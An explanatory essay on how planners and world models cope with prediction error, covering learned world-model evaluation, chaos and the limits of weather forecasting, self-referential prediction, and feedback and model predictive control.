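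Even errors in the relevant numbers do no harm if they are smaller than the differences the planner acts on. This planner rounds each predicted position to the nearest cell before looking up its value, so an error of less than half a cell makes no difference. After four steps, the accumulated error in a coordinate exceeds half a cell about 1% of the time if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 cells per step, and 48% of the time if the standard deviation is 0.35. The planner's success rate stayed at 97% for noise of up to 0.1 cells per step, then fell to 85% at 0.2, 69% at 0.25 and 37% at 0.35. Small enough errors also don't change the robot's choice between fetching the key and forcing the door.

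The same error can be harmless for one task and serious for another. Wang and colleagues compared two models, one with noise on the fixed colour and the other with noise on another irrelevant number. Both succeeded 97% of the time. The researchers then changed the task so that the colour showed which of two cells was the goal and which was a hazard. The model with noise on the colour fell to 82% while the other stayed at 97%, even though the first model's total error was slightly lower. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) therefore argues that a model is accurate only relative to a stated set of policies, value functions and outcomes.

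Decision-relevant error can also mislead, because it is an average and can miss a rare event on which the plan depends. One network learned from 12,000 random moves, which rarely included picking up the key. Its average errors were small, but it never learned that reaching the key means having it. Every simulated route through the door therefore failed, and the agent never reached the goal. Another network, trained to predict only the relevant numbers, had the lowest decision-relevant error of the seven networks but succeeded only 4% of the time, because its rollouts drifted into states unlike its training data. Neither measure ranked the seven networks reliably, so the strong correlation comes from the models with artificial noise.

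Measuring error only on the relevant numbers also requires knowing which numbers are relevant. When Wang and colleagues tried to estimate this from data, they put about 40% of the weight on irrelevant numbers, and the resulting measure predicted success no better than total error. Adding just the fixed colour to the correct list of relevant numbers weakened the measure's correlation with success among the 48 artificial models from −0.98 to −0.45.

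### When the least accurate model planned best

The planner in this grid could look up the exact value of every predicted state in a table. A planner that works from images has no such table and needs another measure of progress. *LeWorldModel* (2026) presents a world model that turns each image into a list of 192 numbers, called an embedding, and predicts how the embedding changes after each action. The goal is also an image. The planner compares many action sequences and favors those whose final predicted embedding is closest to the goal's embedding.

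Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, rebuilt the model independently and tested it on TwoRoom, a simple task in which a dot moves between two rooms through a single door. Singh compared the LeWorldModel team's released version with two rebuilt versions, one from before and one from after corrections to how the training program prepared its data. In the table, a one-step error of 1 means the model predicts no better than assuming that nothing moves. Near goals are places that a recorded agent reached 25 steps later, and distant goals are places it reached 100 steps later.

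| Version | One-step error | Near goals | Distant goals, 50 steps allowed | Distant goals, 150 steps allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh's, before corrections | 0.829 | 78% | 54% | 80% |
| Released | 0.410 | 84% | 12% | 14% |
| Singh's, after corrections | 0.116 | 94% | 20% | 26% |

For near goals, more accurate versions of the model succeeded more often. For distant goals, the least accurate version was by far the best, and the other two often travelled in the wrong direction. With 50 steps allowed in an arena about 192 units across, those two finished on average 117 and 123 units from the goal, while an agent that moved at random finished 111 units away.

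This evidence is narrow because it comes from one task, with a single training run for each version and 50 attempts per test. The least accurate version also based its predictions on one past image and the others on three, so something other than accuracy may explain the difference. Singh gives another reason for caution. One version reached goals in the same room 39 percentage points more often than equally distant goals in the other room, but another version reached them 6 points less often. However, a separate study of LeWorldModel, *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (2026), supports the conclusion in its title. It also cites a 2020 result by Lambert and colleagues that a model with lower prediction error can lead to worse control.

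In *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, Singh (2026) traced the failure to the planner's measure of progress. The corrected version could predict far enough ahead for the planner, which never looked more than 25 steps ahead. Even after 75 steps, the error in its predicted embedding was only 19% of the error from assuming that nothing had moved. But the distance between embeddings was a poor guide to how far apart two places were. It averaged 15.9 for places less than 20 units apart, 20.0 at 60 to 80 units and 20.7 at 100 to 120 units, then fell to 19.9 beyond 150 units. Far from the goal, the planner's score therefore barely distinguished moving closer from moving away, and moving away could even improve it.

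The released version had the same problem. But in the least accurate version, the distance between embeddings kept rising with the true distance, which would explain why it succeeded at distant goals.

Singh then kept the corrected model and replaced only the score. One new score estimated the dot's position from each embedding and used the straight-line distance to the goal. With 150 steps allowed, this raised success at distant goals from 26% to 88%. A second score, trained on recordings to estimate how many steps apart two images were, raised it to 98%. Although the step estimate tracked straight-line distance less closely, it better reflected how far the dot had to travel. For places the same straight-line distance apart, it was on average 24% higher if the wall lay between them, whereas the original score was 4% lower.

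With either new score, the most accurate version beat the 80% that the least accurate one had achieved. But Singh tested the new scores only on the two more accurate versions, so the least accurate one might have improved too.

Prediction error still mattered, because the planner applies its score to predicted embeddings. With the released version, the position score raised success from 14% to 70%, but the step estimate raised it only to 34%. When the step estimate was trained only on real images, its error grew by 74% on the released version's predictions and by 3% on the more accurate version's. Training it on predicted embeddings as well reduced the problem but did not remove it.

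Two other papers also suggest that the problem is the score used to compare plans. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (2026) found that LeWorldModel's distance measure fails even on a simple task, and that comparing four times as many action sequences doesn't make up for it. *Time-to-Goal* (2026) added a network that estimates the time remaining until the goal. The network has 1.6% as many parameters as the world model, and it substantially improved results on long tasks without any change to the world model.

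### Targets beyond the end of the rollout

A planner depends most on its measure of progress when the target lies beyond the end of the rollout, because every sequence it compares stops short of the target. This is why even a planner with a perfect simulator and five-step rollouts did much worse at distant targets in tests by Alrasheed and colleagues.

They also measured a learned model's plannable range, or how far ahead it can guide a planner. At various moments in successful expert demonstrations of robot-arm tasks, they compared the expert's next five actions with 100 random action sequences. They used the model to predict the result of each sequence, then scored the sequence by how close the prediction came to an image from later in the demonstration. The plannable range is how much later that image can be before more than 10% of the random sequences, on average, score better than the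 expert's.

With five-step rollouts, the range was five to ten steps, depending on which of five pretrained image networks supplied the embeddings. The expert needed 16 to 53 steps to finish the tasks. A predictor 81 times as large made better predictions but had the same range.

Longer rollouts did let the planner reach more distant targets. When the target was twenty steps away, about a third of the random sequences beat the expert's after a five-step rollout, but none did after a twenty-step rollout. The short rollouts didn't separate good sequences from bad ones well enough. On one task, the best random sequence ended 40% closer to the target than the average one when the target was five steps away, but only 3% closer when it was twenty steps away. The benefit of reaching the target outweighed the extra prediction error here, although a short horizon can work better when the model is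 inaccurate.

Alrasheed and colleagues then tested the planner on sixteen whole tasks. When planning in pure imagination, it received only the first image and then continued from its own predictions. In the other tests, it received a new image after every step and planned again.

| Method | Success |
|---|---|
| Five-step rollouts in pure imagination | 23% |
| Five-step rollouts with replanning | 30% |
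| Thirty-step rollouts with replanning, same computation | 47% |
| Five-step rollouts with replanning and subgoals five steps ahead | 76% |

New images corrected the planner's estimate of the arm's position, but a five-step rollout still gave little indication of which way to move. Replanning helped more when the rollouts were long enough to reach the goal. With thirty-step rollouts and six times as much computation, replanning raised success from 36% to 52%. In the table, the planner with thirty-step rollouts compared only 17 sequences at a time instead of 100, to keep the computation equal.

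Nearby subgoals helped most, but they came from an expert who had already completed the same task from the same starting position. The 76% result therefore measures how well the model does when given a good route. The model still had to work out the movements between subgoals, and in a related test an untrained model with the same subgoals succeeded less than 1% of the time.

A planner may be able to find such subgoals without an expert. *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors* (2026) describes a method that links images from the model's training data into a map, finds the shortest path to the goal and aims for a point a few moves along it. On a maze task with goals 200 steps away, this raised success from 12% to 85% with the same model and search. A stronger search aimed directly at the distant goal reached 9%. The method depends on training data that covers the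 route, so it would help less in unfamiliar surroundings.

Accuracy, rollout length and the measure of progress each limit planning, so improving one may achieve little while another remains inadequate. Alrasheed and colleagues found this on eight tasks with targets twenty steps away. With five-step rollouts, planning with a perfect simulator succeeded in 4% of attempts and planning with a learned model in 17%. With twenty-step rollouts and the same computation, the simulator's success rate rose to 46% and the learned model's to 29%. The two planners measured distance to the target differently, which probably explains the learned model's lead at five steps, but better predictions seem to have helped only once the rollout could reach the target.

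## What can no planner forecast, however intelligent?

In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew all the forces of nature and the position of everything in the universe at one moment. It could calculate the whole future without the model errors that build up over a long rollout. But even with a perfect model and unlimited computing power, a real planner would have to measure the world from inside it. Tiny measurement errors can grow until the forecast is useless, and some events depend on the forecast itself.

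### Chaos and the length of a forecast

In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting state grow exponentially. If a planner measures the starting state with a small error, its error after time t is on average about

error(t) = initial error × exp(λt)

where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate of growth. The forecast stays useful until the error reaches the largest one the planner can tolerate. Solving for that time gives

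T ≈ (1/λ) ln(tolerance / initial error)

The Lyapunov time, 1/λ, is the time in which an error grows by a factor of about 2.7. If it is one day and the initial error is a thousandth of the largest error the planner can tolerate, the forecast lasts 6.9 days. Measurements a thousand times more precise extend it to 13.8 days, and a further thousandfold improvement adds only another 6.9. Each tenfold gain in precision adds the same 2.3 Lyapunov times. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) describes this pattern as logarithmic returns.

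Heninger applies this to an idealised game of pinball in a calculation for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. Three disks stand at the corners of a triangle on a flat, frictionless board, and the player tries to keep the ball bouncing between them. Each disk has radius R, and the gap between any two is L.

1. If the ball's path would pass the centre of a disk at distance b, the ball hits the disk at an angle θ, where b = R sin θ. A small error db in the path therefore changes the angle by at least db/R.
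2. The bounce turns the ball by 2θ, so the error in its direction is at least 2db/R.
3. The ball travels at least a distance L to the next disk, by which time its path is off by at least (2L/R) db.

With R = 2 cm and L = 5 cm, each bounce multiplies the error by at least 5. An initial error of 10⁻¹⁰ m, about the width of an atom, grows to 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. That is more than a disk's radius, so a ball that should have hit the next disk in the centre could miss it completely.

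A player who could place the ball to within a thousandth of a millimetre could predict about six bounces. Placing it a thousand times more precisely would add about four. AI Impacts argues that quantum mechanics rules out placing the ball more precisely than an atom's width, because fixing its position more exactly would make its velocity less certain. This seems too strong, since the effect is much weaker for heavy objects. For an 80-gram ball, the uncertainty principle would allow a launch roughly ten million times more precise than that. The extra precision would add only ten bounces, and the constant vibration of the atoms in the ball and disks would probably spoil the aim long before that limit.

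### When better measurements stop helping

In ordinary chaos, a planner can always get a longer forecast by measuring more precisely, although the precision needed rises steeply. But the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that forecasts of some fluids fail after a fixed time, however small the initial error is, unless it is exactly zero. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, explains that this fixed limit is what Lorenz meant by the butterfly effect. The simpler equations that made Lorenz famous, published in 1963, are chaotic only in the ordinary sense.

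The stronger limit arises because small features of the weather change faster than large ones. Errors in the position and strength of a cyclone double about every three days. Errors in the clouds inside it double faster, and errors in the small eddies inside the clouds double faster still. The errors then spread from the eddies to the clouds and from the clouds to the cyclone. Better measurements remove errors in the larger features, but the remaining errors are in smaller features, where they grow faster.

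Palmer gives an example. A weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and treats the air inside each box as uniform. Suppose its forecasts are good for 7 days, and that errors grow twice as fast each time the boxes halve in size. The first halving then adds 3.5 days, the next adds 1.75, and so on:

7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days

The table compares this with ordinary chaos, assuming that the first halving adds 3.5 days in both cases.

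| Halvings of the box size | Ordinary chaos | Lorenz's stronger limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 days | 7 days |
| 1 | 10.5 days | 10.5 days |
| 2 | 14 days | 12.3 days |
| 3 | 17.5 days | 13.1 days |
| 10 | 42 days | 14.0 days |

Lorenz estimated from a simplified model that individual cumulus clouds can be predicted about an hour ahead, weather systems a few days ahead and the largest patterns a few weeks ahead.

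Whether real fluids have this property is a mathematical question about the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations of fluid flow. Palmer wrote in 2024 that nobody knew the answer. *The real butterfly effect* (Palmer, Döring and Seregin, 2014) concluded that the effect occurs in the atmosphere, but only intermittently.

Air may always contain enough tiny disturbances to make its motion unpredictable, even if the flap of a butterfly's wing could not cause a tornado. Pielke, Shen and Zeng (2024) argue in Physics Today's *Butterfly effects* that friction between molecules would damp out the flap long before it could. But in *Spontaneous stochasticity amplifies even thermal noise to the largest scales of turbulence*, Bandak, Mailybaev and colleagues (2024) simulated turbulent air in which the only disturbance was the random motion of molecules, and the randomness spread from the smallest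 eddies to the largest. According to their formula, eddies 10 cm across become unpredictable in about 2 seconds, eddies of a metre in 10 seconds and eddies of a kilometre in 17 minutes.

In these simulations, the time hardly depended on how strong the molecular noise was, as Lorenz's argument implies. But Bandak and colleagues used a simplified model with one variable for each size of eddy, because no computer can simulate the full equations for such violent turbulence. Their result makes the stronger limit more plausible but doesn't prove it for real air.

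### Is two weeks the limit for weather?

Weather forecasts can fall short because forecasters lack good models and data, or because the atmosphere can't be predicted any better. In *Atmospheric predictability experiments with a large numerical model* (1982), Lorenz estimated both limits from 100 days of forecasts by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). He compared the forecasts with the actual weather to measure their accuracy, and compared forecasts made at different times for the same day to measure how fast small differences grew even within a single model. He concluded that ten-day forecasts could become at least as good as the seven-day forecasts then available.

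Forecasts have improved a great deal since then. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI models trained on past weather now beat the best physics-based models by standard measures in forecasts of up to ten days, and run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster.

The usual two-week figure for the physical limit on weather forecasts is less well founded than its fame suggests. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace it to a 1966 study in which errors doubled every five days in an early computer model. Later studies with better physics-based models gave slightly longer limits. According to one, cutting the error in today's starting data tenfold would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days. In others that compared nearly identical simulations, errors stopped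 growing after about 17 days outside the tropics and more than 20 days within them.

AI models can't settle the question because they lack the effect that is supposed to cause the limit. When researchers make the initial error a thousand times smaller, it grows very rapidly at first in a physics-based model, as Lorenz's argument predicts. Palmer reports that it didn't in Pangu-Weather, an AI model.

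*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces this to the training data, which leave out most small and fast changes in the atmosphere. A model can learn how these changes affect large weather patterns on average without reproducing the errors that grow from them. The version of Pangu-Weather that advances the weather 24 hours at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. In the version with one-hour steps, the growth of small errors was much closer to that in physics-based models, but forecasts were useful for only 2 days. Some of this drop may be ordinary compounding error, because the one-hour version makes 24 times as many predictions to cover the same period.

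Hassanzadeh and colleagues found the same pattern in a small artificial system, where they could control the training data. Models trained on every variable at the finest time step reproduced the rapid growth of errors, but their forecasts of the large-scale variables were about seven times worse than those of models trained on coarse data. So a less faithful model of a chaotic system can forecast its large patterns better.

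Newer AI weather models produce a range of possible futures instead of one. Chen and colleagues tested four of them on forecasts from a single day in June 2021. Only NeuralGCM began with small enough differences between its possible futures at small scales to show whether they would grow rapidly, and they didn't. In the other three models, these differences were about as large as they could get from the start.

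Vonich and Hakim claim that the weather may be predictable for much longer than two weeks. They adjusted the starting data of GraphCast, an AI model from Google DeepMind, until its forecast matched the weather that had followed. Doing this for 732 starting times in 2020 reduced the error at ten days by 86% on average. For a subset of these times, they fitted the forecasts to a longer period of later weather, and the forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days. They argue that the large-scale atmosphere must be at least this predictable.

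But Vonich and Hakim could find these starting data only because they already knew what the weather had done. Similarly, someone who has watched a ball make 20 bounces could work out its starting position far more precisely than any camera could measure it, but this wouldn't help them predict the next launch. The adjusted data also partly made up for GraphCast's own mistakes. They reduced the error at four days by 62% in GraphCast, but by only 21% in Pangu-Weather. The result weakens the case for a strict two-week limit on forecasting large weather patterns, but planners can't use it yet because, as Vonich and Hakim acknowledge, nobody knows how to find such starting data in advance.

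### What stays predictable

A planner that can't predict what a chaotic system will do on a particular day may still be able to predict its averages. Many chaotic systems stay within a limited set of states, called an attractor, and visit different parts of it with stable frequencies. *Decomposing Ensemble Spread in Lorenz '96 With Learned Stochastic Parameterizations* (2026) compared simulations of a simplified atmosphere with and without small changes to the starting state. The paths soon separated, but their average behaviour remained almost identical. Similarly, nobody can say whether it will rain in London on a given day next spring, but historical records give a good estimate of the probability.

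Forecasters can sometimes do better than historical records. ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) describes an AI model for forecasts up to six weeks ahead. Forecasts lose most of the information in their starting data after about two weeks, but some large weather patterns last longer. One is the Madden–Julian Oscillation, a region of heavy rain that moves slowly eastwards around the tropics. The AI model gives skilful forecasts of the rain clouds in this pattern about eight days further ahead than ECMWF's physics-based model.

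The gains over historical records are small, though. *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning* (Guan, Mouatadid and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that forecasts weekly averages three and four weeks ahead by learning to correct the systematic errors of other models. The method took first place in every category of an international competition in autumn 2025, but its winning scores for rainfall were only 0.06 to 0.07, on a scale where 0 means no better than historical records and 1 is perfect. The physics-based models of all six national and international forecasting centres in the competition scored below 0 for rainfall, which is worse than historical records.

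A planner often needs only the probabilities. If sending emergency supplies early costs $1 million and would prevent $5 million of damage in a flood, a relief agency should send them whenever the probability of a flood is above 20%. It doesn't need to know which streets the water will reach. Palmer reports that relief agencies now act on such thresholds, using forecasts made by running a model about 50 times from slightly different starting states. The weather is much more predictable at some times than at others, and the spread of the results also shows how predictable it is at the time.

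Averages aren't always predictable either. Heninger and Johnson point out that some chaotic systems settle into one of several long-term patterns depending on how they start. In others, they add, the averages change unpredictably. In those cases, even a perfect record of past frequencies could mislead a planner.

### Are people chaotic?

Plans often depend on what other people will do, so it matters whether chaos also limits predictions of human behavior. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) reports that single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically in some conditions and regularly in others. Whole-brain recordings look unpredictable, but researchers can rarely tell whether the cause is chaos or random noise. Where neurons do behave chaotically, the Lyapunov time is usually less than a second.

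AI Impacts concludes that even the most accurate possible copy of a brain would, in the respects that are chaotic, stop matching the original within a second. The formula for forecast length gives a somewhat longer limit: with a Lyapunov time of one second and an initial error of one part in a million, the copy would remain a good match for about 14 seconds. That is still far too short to predict someone's thoughts tomorrow from a scan of their brain today.

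But this limit applies to the detailed activity of neurons, and much of what people do doesn't depend on those details. Most people asked for the capital of France will say Paris, whatever their neurons were doing a minute earlier. AI Impacts accepts that much behaviour is predictable, either because the relevant parts of the brain aren't chaotic or because their average activity is stable. People can also predict others by imagining themselves in the same situation. AI Impacts suggests that such rules of thumb might even work better than a detailed simulation, just as historical records can predict the weather a month ahead better than a weather model.

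The strongest claims about chaos in brains remain speculative. AI Impacts thinks that some important behaviour is probably unpredictable in principle, and presents its arguments as a starting point for discussion. Nobody has shown how often small differences between neurons change a decision that matters. These differences might easily change which word a person uses to turn down an invitation without changing the decision to decline.

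### Forecasts about people who read them

A person can also be unpredictable without chaos. Suppose Anna always has either tea or coffee, and a forecaster has to tell her in advance which one she will choose, but she then picks the other. The forecast will be wrong even if the forecaster knows everything about Anna and has unlimited computing power.

The forecaster may still know exactly what will happen. If it is going to announce "tea", it can write "coffee" in a sealed envelope and be right. The argument therefore limits only what a forecaster can tell Anna. A planner faces the same difficulty when it predicts its own choice and then takes that prediction into account when choosing.

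Forecasts of quantities are easier, because a correct one always exists if people's reactions to the forecast have no sudden jumps. Suppose a traffic app announces what percentage of drivers will use a bridge, and some drivers avoid the bridge if it is likely to be busy. If the app announces x%, the actual figure is 80 − 0.6x. An app that ignores this reaction might announce 80%, and only 32% of drivers would use the bridge. If it announces 50%, then 50% will use it. Herbert Simon, who co-designed the General Problem Solver, used this kind of reasoning in 1954 to argue that published election forecasts can be correct even though they influence voters. Anna's reaction does have a jump, because a change in the announcement switches her from one drink to the other.

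Financial markets can be hard to predict for a similar reason. If traders learn that a share price usually rises on Fridays, they will buy on Thursdays, and the pattern will disappear. AI Impacts calls such markets anti-inductive. A planner could still profit from a pattern that nobody else has noticed, but probably not for long if others can copy its trades.

The physicist David Wolpert proved a more general limit in *Physical Limits of Inference* (2008). He considered any device that someone can set up to answer a yes-or-no question about the world, whether it predicts, observes or remembers. No such device can correctly answer "Will your answer be no?" If it answers yes, the correct answer is no, and if it answers no, the correct answer is yes.

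Wolpert extended the argument to two devices, A and B, whose questions can be chosen independently. Suppose A is asked whether B will answer yes, and B is asked whether A will answer no. A is right only if the two answers are the same, and B is right only if they are different, so at least one device must be wrong. The two devices therefore cannot both be able to answer every question about each other correctly.

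The proof doesn't depend on the laws of physics or on how fast the devices are, so it applies even in a world without chaos or chance. But it only rules out a guarantee of being right about everything. One device might still predict the other perfectly, and both might be right about almost every question anyone would want to ask.

### Agents that model each other

Two planners that learn about each other face a further problem. Suppose two programs, A and B, play rock-paper-scissors many times, and each tries to predict the other's next move. To predict B, A needs a model of how B chooses. But B chooses by predicting A, so A's model of B has to include B's model of A, which has to include A's model of B, and so on.

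A learner can avoid this regress if the other player's actual strategy is among the possibilities it considers. Game theorists say its beliefs then contain a grain of truth. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that in a repeated game, players with such beliefs eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by changing strategy alone.

A suitable set of strategies is hard to find. It has to include the best responses of players who consider every strategy in the set, and working out such a response usually takes more computation than any of those strategies. AIXI, for example, considers every environment that a computer could simulate, but no computer can run AIXI, so its hypotheses don't include a world with a second AIXI in it.

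Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benja Fallenstein proposed an answer in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016). It uses a reflective oracle, the idealised device that later helped to fill the gap in the argument for Self-AIXI. A program can query the oracle about whether another program will output 1 with a probability greater than p. The oracle returns yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is smaller. If the two are equal, it may return either at random.

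This freedom to answer at random lets the oracle handle programs that behave like Anna. One such program queries the oracle on whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the probability were above one half, the oracle would answer yes and the program would never output 1. If it were below one half, the oracle would answer no and the program would always output 1. Both cases are contradictory, so the probability must be exactly one half, and the oracle must answer yes or no with equal probability. The oracle then has the right probability but can't predict the outcome.

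With such an oracle, Leike and colleagues defined a set of strategies that includes the best responses to beliefs about that same set. They proved that agents that explore by Thompson sampling can learn to play close to a Nash equilibrium in an unknown environment. No computer can run a reflective oracle directly. A program can approximate one by repeatedly revising its answers until they settle, but nobody can tell from its output when they have settled. Real planners therefore have to use cruder models of one another, and those models can be wrong.

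### Predicting the winner without the moves

A chess player has to predict an opponent who is also trying to predict her, yet it is often easy to say who will win. The essay *Belief in Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2008) gives the example of a game between Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, and an ordinary amateur. An observer would have to play as well as Kasparov to predict all his moves, but even an observer who plays much worse can be almost certain that he will win.

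Predicting Kasparov's exact moves is far harder than predicting that he will beat a much weaker player. Someone who guessed each move correctly half the time would have about a one in a trillion chance of guessing 40 in a row. But under the standard formula for chess ratings, a player rated 800 points above an opponent should get about 99% of the available points. An observer can predict the win without knowing which of the many possible winning games will be played.

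The observer's confidence comes from knowing what Kasparov is trying to achieve and how good he is at it. Suppose the observer wrote down an honest probability for each move Kasparov might make, and a program then picked its moves at random using those probabilities. The observer would be just as uncertain about the program's next move as about Kasparov's. But the program would play far worse, because it would often pick moves that Kasparov would have recognized as mistakes.

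This kind of prediction works only when one side has a large enough advantage and skill can affect the outcome. The observer couldn't predict the winner if two champions of equal strength were playing, or if the players were tossing coins. The prediction also depends on Kasparov seeing each of the amateur's moves before he replies. If he had to write down all 40 of his moves before the game began, he would probably lose, because after a few unexpected replies his list would contain blunders and illegal moves.

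## How can a plan succeed when the forecast fails?

Kasparov's advantage over the amateur depends on seeing the result of each move before he chooses the next. Such feedback can also bring a physical system to a chosen state and hold it there, even if nobody could have forecast its path.

### A quantity that doubles

Suppose a quantity doubles at every step, and a random disturbance also moves it up or down by as much as 0.001. A controller tries to keep it near zero by subtracting a correction. With x for the quantity, w for the disturbance and u for the correction,

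next x = 2x + w − u

If the controller measures the starting value to within 0.001 and never measures again, its error doubles at each step and can grow by another 0.001. After n steps the error can reach 0.001 × (2^(n+1) − 1), which is about 2 after ten steps and about 2,100 after twenty.

Now suppose the controller measures the quantity at every step, again to within 0.001, and subtracts twice the measured value. This cancels the doubling and leaves only twice the measurement error plus that step's disturbance. The quantity therefore stays within 2 × 0.001 + 0.001 = 0.003 of zero, however many steps the process runs. The controller doesn't need to forecast any of the disturbances to keep it there.

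The controller still needs to predict that the quantity is about to double, but this prediction covers only one step and can be rough. If the controller subtracts 1.9 times the measured value, the quantity stays within about 0.0032, and if it subtracts 1.5 times, within 0.005. Any multiple between 1 and 3 keeps the quantity within some fixed limit. Without feedback, a similar mistake is much more serious. Someone who thinks the growth factor is 1.9 will predict that an uncontrolled quantity grows from 1 to 613 in ten steps, when it reaches 1,024.

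### How much must the controller observe?

The data-rate theorem answers this question for linear systems, in which the next state is a weighted sum of the present state and the action, plus any disturbance. Such a system has a growth factor λ for each of its independent directions of motion. To stabilise it, the controller must receive more than

Σ log₂ |λ|

bits of observation per step, where the sum includes only growth factors above 1. Sekhar Tatikonda and Sanjoy Mitter proved a general version for systems without noise, and Nair and Evans (2005), in *Stabilizability of stochastic linear systems with finite feedback data rates*, covered random disturbances and noisy measurements. A system with growth factors of 2, 1.5 and 0.5 needs more than 1 + 0.58 = 1.58 bits per step. The last direction costs nothing because deviations in it shrink by themselves.

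The doubling example needs more than log₂ 2 = 1 bit per step. Each step doubles the range of values the quantity might have. The answer to one yes-or-no question can only halve that range again, and the disturbance then widens it by as much as 0.001 on each side. After 1,000 steps, the quantity could be anywhere within about 1 of zero. If the sensor can instead report whether the quantity is in the lower, middle or upper third of its range, the range settles at 0.003 on each side.

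Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018) proved in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* that three is the smallest number of possible messages that works here, if that number must stay the same at every step. For a growth factor of *a*, the minimum is the whole-number part of *a*, plus one. A single bit is therefore enough for any growth factor of at least 1 but less than 2.

Their controller also copes with disturbances that have no upper limit. Every so often, the sensor uses its message to report whether the quantity is still within the expected range. If it isn't, the controller stops correcting and searches larger and larger ranges until it finds the quantity again. *Stabilizing a system with an unbounded random gain* (2018) shows that a finite number of bits can stabilize a system even when its growth factor varies unpredictably.

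Forecasting the doubling quantity 100 steps ahead would take about 100 extra bits of precision in the first measurement, and the disturbances would still spoil the forecast. Controlling it for 100 steps takes only slightly more bits in total, but they arrive a few at a time, when the controller can use them. According to *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019), the same sum of logarithms gives the minimum rate for holding some nonlinear systems at an equilibrium point, provided the growth factors come from the system's behaviour close to that point. Recovering from any starting state is a harder problem.

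### Model predictive control

Most real tasks involve many variables and a trade-off between accuracy and effort, so a controller can't simply cancel every deviation. Chemical plants and oil refineries often use model predictive control, which repeats four steps:

1. Measure the present state.
2. Use a model to find the sequence of actions with the lowest predicted cost over the next k steps, including an estimate of the cost after that.
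3. Carry out only the first action.
4. Observe the result, discard the rest of the sequence and start again.

Each sequence is an open-loop plan, but the controller never follows it past the first action. The later actions matter only because they help it choose the best first action.

Yu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *The Power of Predictions in Online Control*, calculated how many upcoming disturbances, k, a controller needs to know. They studied linear systems in which the penalty rises with the square of each deviation and each action, and gave the controller exact knowledge of the next k disturbances. They compared its total penalty over T steps with that of an ideal controller that knows every disturbance in advance. The difference stays below a fixed amount, however long the task, if k grows in proportion to log T. A million-step task therefore needs only about twice as much foresight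 as a thousand-step task.

Each additional step of foresight helps exponentially less. Suppose the controller in the doubling example minimizes the sum of x² + u² over all steps. By the formula of Yu and colleagues, the best controller multiplies the weight it gives an expected disturbance by about 0.38 for each step further away the disturbance is. A disturbance five steps away therefore affects the present action less than 1% as much as an immediate one.

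Forecasts of the distant future can therefore be poor without doing much harm. Zhang, Li and Li (2021), in *On the Regret Analysis of Online LQR Control with Predictions*, proved a bound on a controller's loss of performance in which the weight of a forecasting error shrinks exponentially with how far ahead the forecast looks. But they assumed that the controller has an exact model of how the system responds to its actions, and that only its forecasts of disturbances can be wrong.

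Nguyen (2025), in *Empirical Study of Dynamic Regret in Online Model Predictive Control*, simulated errors in disturbance forecasts and in the whole model, using a system with two variables and tasks of 20 to 200 steps. When only the disturbance forecasts were wrong, the performance loss grew more slowly than the length of the task at every level of error. When the whole model was wrong, the loss grew more slowly than the task length only if the errors were small and the horizon was long enough.

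### Trusting an estimated model

A controller usually has to estimate from data how its system behaves. The simplest approach, called certainty equivalence, is to plan as if the estimate were exactly right. Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, studied this approach for linear systems with quadratic costs. They proved that

extra cost ≤ C ε²

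where ε limits the error in the estimated dynamics and C depends on the system. The bound holds only when ε is small enough. The table shows the extra cost in the doubling example, again with a cost of x² + u² per step, when the controller underestimates the growth factor.

| Estimated growth factor | Extra cost |
|---|---|
| 1.95 | 0.4% |
| 1.9 | 1.9% |
| 1.8 | 9% |
| 1.5 | 210% |
| 1.4 | Unlimited |

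When a model's error is small, halving it cuts the resulting loss in performance to about a quarter. A small error moves the controller a small distance from the best policy, where performance changes very little, so the loss grows with the square of that distance. Four times as much data typically halves the estimation error, which also cuts the loss to about a quarter.

With an estimate of 1.4, the controller subtracts only 0.99 times the quantity at each step, which leaves slightly more than before, so the quantity grows forever. Robust control guards against such failures by choosing a policy that works acceptably for every model within a given range. The guaranteed limit on its extra cost is proportional to ε instead of ε², but the guarantee covers larger errors. Mania and colleagues conclude that allowing for model error is important when uncertainty is moderate, but trusting the estimate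 works better once the error is small.

### Steering a chaotic system

The sensitivity that spoils forecasts of a chaotic system can also make it easier to steer, because a small push soon has a large effect. Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990), in *Controlling Chaos*, based a method on this. A chaotic system keeps passing close to cycles that it would repeat forever if it landed on them exactly. These cycles are unstable, so it soon drifts away again. The method holds the system on one of them:

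1. Record the system's behaviour, find some of these cycles in the data and choose the one with the best performance.
2. Measure how quickly the system moves away from the cycle in some directions and towards it in others, and how the cycle shifts when an adjustable setting changes slightly.
3. Wait until the system comes close to the cycle by itself.
4. On each pass, adjust the setting so that the next pass falls on a line along which the system approaches the cycle without further help.

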